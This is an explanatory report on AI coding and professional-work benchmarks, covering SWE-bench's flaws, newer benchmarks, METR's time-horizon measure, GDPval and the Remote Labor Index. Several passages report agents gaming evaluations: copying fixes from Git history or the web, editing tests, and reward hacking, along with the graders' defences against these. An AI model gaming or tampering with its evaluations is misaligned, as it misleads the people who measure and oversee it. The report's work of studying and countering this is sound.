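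OpenAI traced these faults to both benchmarks' reuse of tests from real software projects. Programmers write such a test to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and have no reason to make it fair to somebody who solves the problem differently. OpenAI retracted its recommendation and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, but it did not name a replacement.

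### How a model can pass a broken task

If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points to a score. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore have earned at least 10.3 points on broken tasks, about a third of the points available there. If it solved only 85% of the sound tasks, it earned 59.5 points on them and 20.8 on broken tasks, so it passed more than two-thirds of the supposedly unfair tasks. The 10.3-point minimum falls to 7.7 with the agents' count of 27.4% broken tasks and rises to 14.4 with the engineers' count of 34.1%.

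Weak tests explain some of this, because a model can pass them with incomplete work. On 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers named weak tests more often than any other fault. Even if Fable 5 passed all of these tasks, by the engineers' count at least 5 points of its score came from tasks with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading prompts. A model can pass such a task by guessing what the original programmer did, for instance from naming conventions in the surrounding code. It can also remember the fix from training or find it during the test.

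Agents quite often looked up existing fixes during the test. Programmers record a project's changes with a program called Git, and if the evaluator's copy includes later changes, an agent can read the solution there. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, studied this in June 2026 and found that Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of its successes (reported in Hyrax, 2026). When Cursor closed off the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

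The 63% figure overstates how much the model depended on looking things up. Those tasks account for about 55 points of its score, but it lost only 14 points when it could no longer look things up. It could apparently pass most of those tasks without help, or at least from memory alone. Still, 14 points is more than the 11-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's June results, so evaluators who handled Git history differently could easily have ranked the models differently. The Center for AI Safety had changed its setup to stop models from reading answers in the history.

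### Can OpenAI judge benchmarks fairly?

OpenAI had a commercial interest in both decisions, since its competitors were ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 held the published record on SWE-bench Verified in February, and GPT-5.5 trailed Fable 5 by almost 22 points on SWE-bench Pro in June. The testing firm Artificial Analysis later replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index of coding agents. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, rose from 65 to 76 points as a result and overtook Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which had 73. The index is an average of three tests, so replacing one raised GPT-5.5's score as much as a gain of about 33 points on that test would have, although the model had not changed.

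But Artificial Analysis made that switch in mid-June, before OpenAI published its audit, because models were copying solutions from the projects' history. Epoch AI, which is also independent of OpenAI, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". The LessWrong audit of SWE-bench Pro was harsher than OpenAI's and came out five months earlier. A commenter on that post later audited the whole set and estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. That estimate is lower than OpenAI's, but it seems to leave out tasks whose only fault is a weak test.

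OpenAI was also correcting itself, since it had helped create SWE-bench Verified and had recommended SWE-bench Pro. Anyone can open the pylint test and see the import. So it seems well established that both benchmarks have serious faults, whatever OpenAI's motives, but the 30% figure is a rough estimate.

The commenter reported the faults to the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro and got no reply. Scale AI has since taken a different approach in a newer benchmark, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*. Software engineers write questions about how a program behaves, such as what a mail server does when a delivery keeps timing out, and an AI model grades the answers against a rubric. The 124 questions cover 11 projects that Scale AI selected from SWE-bench Pro.

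### The benchmarks in use at the end of 2026

The results table in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model announcement of September 2026, has no scores for any version of SWE-bench. It lists Terminal-Bench 4.0, FrontierCode 1.1 and DeepSWE, which had replaced SWE-bench Pro in Artificial Analysis' index.

DeepSWE, made by the data company Datacurve, has 113 tasks. According to Epoch AI, people wrote them from scratch and never submitted them to the projects involved, so there are no solutions online for a model to copy or remember. The graders check what the program does, regardless of what its functions are called. This design avoids most of the older benchmarks' faults, but DeepSWE soon stopped distinguishing between the top models. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra, Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 all score about 74%, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0 they score 57.9%, 19.1% and 52.6%. Artificial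 Analysis replaced DeepSWE in October, after four months.

Terminal-Bench's tasks range from training models to maintaining systems. According to *Terminal-Bench* (2026), each task in version 2.0 comes with its own simulated computer, a human-written solution and tests of the result. The tests need not come from a past bug fix, but they can still be flawed. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* attributes the defects in version 2.0 to changes in outside software, too little time or memory for valid solutions, and instructions that did not match the tests.

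Terminal-Bench's organisers now treat repairs as ongoing work. For version 4.0, released in August 2026, they fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because solutions had become public. The remaining 66 tasks each have an eight-hour limit. Evaluators must rerun every model when the first digit of the version number changes, but only need to regrade old attempts when the second does. Version 4.1, released in November, kept the same tasks and improved the graders. It runs the agent's code under a separate, low-privilege account to make the grading harder to tamper with.

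According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, an AI judge also reads the full record of every attempt that passes the tests. An attempt scores zero if the agent edited the tests or fetched the solution from the web. The agent may read a software library's documentation, and it isn't penalized for searching for the answer if it doesn't find it and then solves the task itself.

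FrontierSWE mainly tests endurance. Version 2, from September 2026, has 34 tasks with up to 20 hours for each, such as rebuilding Git in the programming language Zig or training a model to forecast the weather. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* notes that each attempt scores between 0 and 100%, and that the headline figure is the average of five attempts per task. A model could therefore score 70% by doing most of the work on every task, without finishing 70% of them. Every model runs in the same simple scaffold, which makes the models easier to compare but may understate what they can do in their developers' own products.

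FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the maker of Devin, tries to grade quality as well as correctness. It tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the original 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They also divided their criteria into blockers, which a change must meet, and lesser points such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. In the current version, 2.0, which has 132 tasks, a change that meets every blocker scores between 70% and 100%.

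Several of the grading methods directly address the faults in SWE-bench. An AI model can adapt the tests to the names that a solution uses, so a different name for `get_annotation` need not cause a failure. If the agent writes its own tests, they must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the bug. Other checks look for changes to files unrelated to the task. Before releasing a task, its author also tries to get a deliberately bad solution to pass and a good one to fail.

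Judging quality can also bring back the problem of unstated requirements. In one C++ task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The output is identical, but the lines could end up in different places if somebody later changed the function. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change scored zero. Many experienced programmers would agree with the objection, but others would accept the change and mention the issue in a comment. The task description did not make clear whether the change was acceptable.

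The table gives leading scores on the three benchmarks. The Terminal-Bench results come from Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. The FrontierSWE results come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, which reports figures from Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.2. The FrontierCode results are for Main, the 100 hardest tasks of version 1.1.

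| Benchmark | What earns credit | Leading scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (November 2026) | Passing all tests | Kimi K3.1 Pro 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1% | Artificial Analysis |
| FrontierSWE v2 (November 2026) | Partial progress on very long tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2% | Hindustan Times |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (September 2026) | Meeting every blocker, then quality | Claude Fable 5 53.5%, Claude Opus 5 53.4%, GPT-6 Astra 53.3% | OpenAI |

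None of these results identifies a clear leader. Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks, so the margin of error on a single score is up to 11 points either way, and FrontierSWE has about half as many tasks. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists margins of roughly 3 points, but these reflect only the variation between runs. It also lists costs, which can differ far more than scores. In October, GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol both solved 58.2% of the tasks, but Astra cost about $3,300 and Sol about $600.

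The top three scores on FrontierCode are within 0.2 points of one another, and the instructions the models received may have affected their scores by more than that. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra prompt that told it to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files and to aim for "clean, mergeable code", which is close to what the benchmark rewards. OpenAI says it did not tune the prompt for the test and that Codex normally uses a similar one.

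Cognition also has an interest in the results, since it sells coding agents. Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false positives (wrong solutions that pass) than SWE-bench Pro, but elsewhere in the announcement the 81% refers to all grading errors. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark itself, but the public can't inspect 100 random tasks the way the LessWrong author did with SWE-bench Pro. Terminal-Bench publishes its tasks and repairs, so anyone can report a fault, but agents with web access can also search for the answers.

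## What does METR's time-horizon chart measure?

Scores of 67% on Terminal-Bench and 53% on FrontierCode have no common unit, and neither can exceed 100%. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, instead measures AI models in human working time. Its chart plots each model's time horizon against its release date. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time skilled people need to complete the task. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

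Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world. When METR announced the paper, it said a reason for choosing task length was that agents often had the skill for each step but struggled to string many steps together.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, and the longest would take more than 20 hours. Tasks between these extremes include looking up a fact, writing a function and training a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories). Each task has full instructions and an automatic scorer, and must be one coherent piece of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour mathematics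 problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times.

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals to attempt the task and times them, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), each task typically gets about four attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task length is two hours. For 29% of the tasks in version 1.1 of the suite, METR had too few usable times and used an expert's estimate instead.

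Next, METR runs each AI model on every task, usually six to eight times, and records each run as a success or a failure. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for every task length t:

p(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the recorded successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from larger families of similar tasks. For example, a task in a family of four has half the weight of a task with no similar ones.

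Suppose that a model has h = 8 hours and β = 0.7. For an eight-hour task the two logarithms cancel and p is 1/2. Each halving of the task length then multiplies the odds of success by e⁰·⁷, or about 2. The odds are 1 to 1 at eight hours, 2 to 1 at four hours and 4 to 1 at two hours, which gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | 15 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h | 32 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
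| Predicted success | 97% | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The 80% horizon is the task length t at which β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals ln 4, or 1.386, because an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. With β = 0.7 and h = 8 hours, the logarithms differ by 1.386/0.7 = 1.98, so t is 8/2¹·⁹⁸, or about 2.0 hours. A flatter curve with the same h would have a much shorter 80% horizon.

METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. A straight line therefore means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR does not use the release dates to estimate the horizons.

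### Common misreadings

The hours on METR's time-horizon chart measure the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. Many readers instead take a time horizon to be the time an AI system can work unattended. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter, said that AI had been doubling the time it can "stay on task" every seven months. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less.

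The chart compares different tasks and doesn't follow the risk of failure through a single one, so it doesn't show how long an AI can work before it starts making mistakes. Banyan Hill also treats it as if it did. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the chart's curve can arise even when the risk is constant within every task and differs only between tasks. Its shape is therefore not enough to support some analysts' conclusion that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

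Suppose, for illustration, that half of all tasks are fragile, with a 50% chance of failure for each hour of human work, and the other half are sturdy, with an 8% chance. The average success rate is then 71% on one-hour tasks, 55% on two-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks. In relative terms, the rate drops by 23% with the second hour, 18% with the third and only 9% with the eighth. The hourly risk seems to decline, but only because nearly all the long tasks that agents still solve are sturdy. Repeated runs of the same task can help to distinguish a real decline in risk from this effect. Zhao's results from such runs don't support a falling risk, but they rest on assumptions that can't be verified with METR's data.

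It is also a mistake to read the charted horizon as applying to all kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields the method hardly works. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt with video understanding, where the time people needed poorly predicted whether AI would succeed.

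Even within software, an eight-hour horizon doesn't correspond to a programmer's working day, because the people METR times start without any knowledge of the project, as a new hire or freelancer would. Someone who already knows the code might finish the same task much sooner, so METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long equivalent work takes professionals in their own jobs.

The most consequential misreading of the chart is that a model can be relied on for tasks up to its horizon. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects to the 50% threshold, and his objection has force for anyone who wants to delegate work. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% horizon was about the same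 as for older models, so Opus 4.5 set no record at that threshold.

METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. In the example above, the curve would put the 99% horizon at about five minutes, but the curve is unreliable that far out. The choice of threshold therefore greatly affects estimates of what a model can do today, but apparently has much less effect on estimates of how fast models improve. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability but has not measured it.

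The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, many of which a model always completes or always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of model-task pairs, all runs had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and succeeded at the fitted rates.

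This consistency makes the models more useful than they would be if each run succeeded or failed independently. In that case, a model with β = 0.7 would need tasks about five times shorter than its ordinary horizon to have an even chance of four successes in a row. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon for four successes was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. A user who knew which tasks belonged to the reliable third could delegate those with some confidence, but task length alone doesn't identify them.

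### Three versions of the chart

The first version, from March 2025, used 170 tasks and showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR released version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scorers had errors or agents could easily cheat on them. METR's release note compares the two versions:

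| | First version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (original release) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min |
| Horizon of o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
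| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 original models for version 1.1, so the two trends are based on overlapping but different sets of models. Among the models in both versions, the older ones now scored lower and the newer ones higher, which steepened the trend line through them. The doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth. METR attributes most of the changes to the different tasks and random variation between runs, and only a small part to new testing software. The long-run doubling time didn't change, partly because METR could not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused their old values.

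Adding more long tasks made the time-horizon estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But people had been timed completing only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

On 20 November 2026 METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time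 of seven months.

It is harder to say whether growth has sped up recently. The 110-day doubling time is shorter than version 1.1's estimate for the period since 2023 but longer than its estimate for the period since 2024. Comparisons between versions also mix changes in the models with changes in the tasks.

### What happened when models outgrew the tasks

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how saturation affects a time horizon. It was 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve to each sample. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the upper part of the interval depended entirely on extending the curve to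 lengths METR had never tested. David Rein of METR warned readers that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

METR can locate the point at which a model succeeds half the time only if its suite has enough tasks that the model usually fails, and it had too few for Opus 4.6. METR's Ajeya Cotra, in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. Cotra adds that agents had done better than their measured horizons suggested on some very well-specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a compiler. The 12-hour estimate could therefore be too low as well as too high.

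Because there are so few hard tasks, the result also depends on statistical choices that would otherwise matter little. In a March 2026 research note, METR's Alexander Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model occasionally failed very easy tasks, on which a steep curve would predict almost certain success. The fitting method heavily penalises failures where the curve predicts success, so it produced a flatter curve, which falls to 50% only at longer task lengths. Without those failures the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

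Barry tried eleven other ways of drawing the curve, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR had also just corrected one of its own settings, which had made all the curves slightly too flat and inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Almost all of these changes stay within the published intervals, so the intervals deserve more attention than the points on the chart usually get.

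A handful of tasks can change a model's time horizon more than the choice of curve does. About 15% of the suite is public, and when Barry left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most models the change was only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks in which the agent has to optimise something. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had failed every time. The scores seem to be genuine, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Opus 4.6 is also strong at this type of work elsewhere.

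Illegitimate successes are a particular danger at the long end of the chart, where there are so few tasks that a few such successes could raise a horizon by hours. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs that may involve reward hacking. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. With these checks, restarts and repairs, an evaluation of about 1,000 runs takes one to two weeks, although the runs alone should in theory take only a day.

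In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the model's result at roughly 16 hours, right at that limit. METR's main problem was then finding harder tasks, which it addressed in the November update.

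### Tidy tasks and judgment tasks

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. The first reason is that the tasks are unrealistic, which Witkin supports with a list of differences from real work that METR published with the original paper. A program scores every task, which rules out work that calls for value judgments. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with others, few tasks require it to use a limited resource well, and very few penalize mistakes.

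METR agrees with much of this. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. Its original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points to a similar gap, estimating that agents at the company completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026.

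Witkin's conclusion still goes too far if it means the chart measures nothing of substance. Human working time predicts AI success well across METR's software tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian, who are otherwise critical, confirm this with better statistical models. The chart is good evidence that AI can now do much larger pieces of well-specified software work. It provides little evidence about work with vague goals, and there is a reason to expect AI to be weaker at it. Developers have improved AI's coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct solutions. This is easiest when a program can check the solutions, and METR also needed tasks that could be checked this way.

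METR tried to test the other kind of work with the judgment tasks in the November update, which cover abilities that would matter for automating AI research. In one task, models design new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers rate the designs. In another, models score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people.

The results of the design task depend on the standard applied. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Apparently a design can pass without being one that METR would want to use. Models have improved at this task, but there is no equivalent of a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks whose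 results are hard to verify. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said that much more work is needed.

### How reliable is the human clock?

Witkin's other main objection is that METR bases its results on an exceedingly small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes the people it times as contracted professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of them from the world's top 100 universities. That answers the charge that they lack skill, but they are hardly typical of professional software developers. The small number of attempts per task is also a problem. Barry estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. A task that an expert estimated at 12 hours might easily be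 a four-hour task.

The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include some whose lengths METR overestimated, just as the highest scores in an exam include some lucky ones. These overestimates make the strongest models look better than they are. Barry's rough correction lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though the uncertainty is so large that the true effect could be close to zero. A simpler check, capping all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

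*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took up the same question in late November and carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. It also counted failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. People who gave up on a task would have needed longer than those who finished, so including them makes the tasks longer and raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Barry's correction has the opposite effect, so treating the human times more carefully doesn't always lower the horizons.

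The largest uncertainty comes from the choice of people METR timed. If they were systematically faster or slower than the intended experts, by as much as individuals typically differ, all horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a reported 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as recorded, the line on the chart moves up but doesn't get steeper, because a rise from one hour to four becomes a rise from 2.3 hours to 9.2, which is still two doublings.

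An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, they would have finished sooner than an average expert, so the recorded lengths of the hard tasks would be too short and real growth would be faster than the chart shows. Testing this requires data on who attempted which task, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for it. If the lengths of long tasks were instead overestimated, real growth would be slower than the chart shows. Still, Witkin's objection to the sample seems much stronger against a statement like "this model has a 12-hour horizon" than against the finding that horizons grow exponentially.

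### Does every doubling mean the same?

On the chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two rises are equally hard for AI. METR's formula assumes they are, because it has difficulty increasing linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the shape of that relationship, and estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks based on which models had solved it.

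The line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. In the flat range, a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly more difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from a 4-minute to a 15-minute horizon with only a small gain in ability, while the same proportional increase at longer horizons requires a much larger gain. The new curves also predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's method did.

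This mainly affects models from the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of Nguyen and Fithian's revised horizons fall outside METR's original intervals. For the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated a general ability score for each model, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore work better as a ranking of ability than as a literal conversion into hours. Barry likewise calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for what AI models find difficult.

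The flat stretch matters less now that leading models are far above it, but there could be others. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than those in version 1.1 should follow the same straight line. If difficulty barely rises between, say, 40 and 200 hours, a slightly better model could have a horizon several times longer, whereas if it rises steeply, even a large improvement could barely lengthen the horizon.

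## How do today's benchmarks of wider economic work operate, and what have they found?

METR measures the size of a task in hours of human work. In 2025 OpenAI instead used the price a client had paid. Its SWE-Lancer benchmark contains over 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, with total payouts of $1 million, according to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025). Using prices gives large jobs more weight than small ones and lets scores be stated as money earned. The leading models of the time could not complete most of the jobs. In OpenAI's account of its benchmarks, SWE-Lancer comes just before GDPval, which covers paid work well beyond software.

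GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out in autumn 2025, and APEX-Agents followed in January 2026. All three consist of professional work done on a computer. When Brand and Burnham compared them in February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index. A reader could therefore have cited whichever score supported their argument.

### GDPval

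Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they chose the computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings. They counted an occupation as computer-based if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with more weight for important and frequent tasks. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

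Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total, based on work they had produced. Other experts reviewed each task about five times. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and bases its reported scores on them. It reports an average working time of seven hours, but half the tasks in the full set take four hours or less each, and a few take weeks.

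Most tasks come with reference files and ask for a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation. One task on Artificial Analysis' site asks for a stage plot for a touring band. The request specifies how to number the loudspeakers on the stage floor (counterclockwise from stage right) and which microphones to leave out. Occupational experts thought 89% of the requests were about as specific as real ones. OpenAI also tried requests that were 42% as long, without hints on where to find the data or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

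GDPval's percentages come from blind comparisons with a professional's work, so a score of around 50% means rough parity with the people who wrote the tasks. If a second professional, exactly as good as the first, did all the tasks, judges would prefer each person's work equally often, and the second would win or tie in a little over half of the comparisons. Even an excellent professional would not reach 100%.

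At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 was already close to parity, with 47.6%. Judges liked its layout and slides best, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder (2025) objected that neat formatting can win points for work whose content is no better, and that more than 80% of the deliverables are PDFs, Excel files or other non-text formats. This formatting advantage disappears on plain text. However, presentation is part of the job in many of these occupations, and the judges also looked beyond it, most often rejecting AI work because it had not fully followed the instructions.

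Work that loses a comparison on GDPval may still be useful. OpenAI asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. About 3% was catastrophic, a category that includes errors such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In 23% of cases, they disagreed with the first judge and preferred GPT-5's version.

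Brand and Burnham found another problem, which will grow with time. Over half of the tasks depend on web research, and about 5% are written from the perspective of a date that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model that attempts it later can look up what happened, so its score might rise without any gain in ability.

### The Remote Labor Index

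Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, built *Remote Labor Index* from finished freelance projects instead of asking experts to write tasks. They bought the projects from freelancers, mostly on Upwork, for an average of $41 each, and kept 240 of the 550 they collected. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's finished work, and the hours and price the freelancer reported.

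The projects took 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, and cost about $600. Among the public projects that Brand and Burnham looked up, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations took 60 hours, an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments took 30, and a set of interior designs for an apartment took 22.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded remote projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting for results, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded work that judges could not easily inspect in a web viewer, such as back-end programming. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leans towards design, video, architecture and audio, so it tests little of what AI coding agents do best.

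Three people compare each piece of AI work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted. Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, but found that a design could meet every written criterion and still look unprofessional.

The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval, but agreement is easy when almost all the AI work fails. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. When judges had to say which of two AI deliverables was better, or call a tie, they agreed in 57% of cases, against 33% expected by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the automation rate to fall as AI work becomes more complex. The judges took 11 minutes per project on average, which is enough to reject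 a video that lasts 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes but may be too little to find the faults in nearly professional work.

In October 2025 the best system, an AI agent called Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Across all systems, judges found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. The successes included sound effects for a video game, logos, written reports and interactive charts. Manus' six projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so it had succeeded mainly on cheap ones. Its score would have been 1.2% if projects were weighted by their price, as in SWE-Lancer.

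Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both deliverables in real applications and inspects them. The center adjusted the judge until its verdicts on four earlier models matched the human acceptance rate of 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%, but it still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human judges did.

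A bathroom design shows how such errors can happen. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI models are still weak at operating 3D software.

### APEX-Agents

The recruitment company Mercor built the benchmark APEX-Agents to test how agents work with an office's disorganized shared files. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers spent five to ten days on invented client projects. One expert played the client, and the others took roles such as partner and analyst. Their e-mails, spreadsheets, drafts and reports became 33 "worlds" with an average of 166 files each. The experts then wrote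 480 tasks, 160 for each profession, that an agent can solve only by using these files. The agent has no web access.

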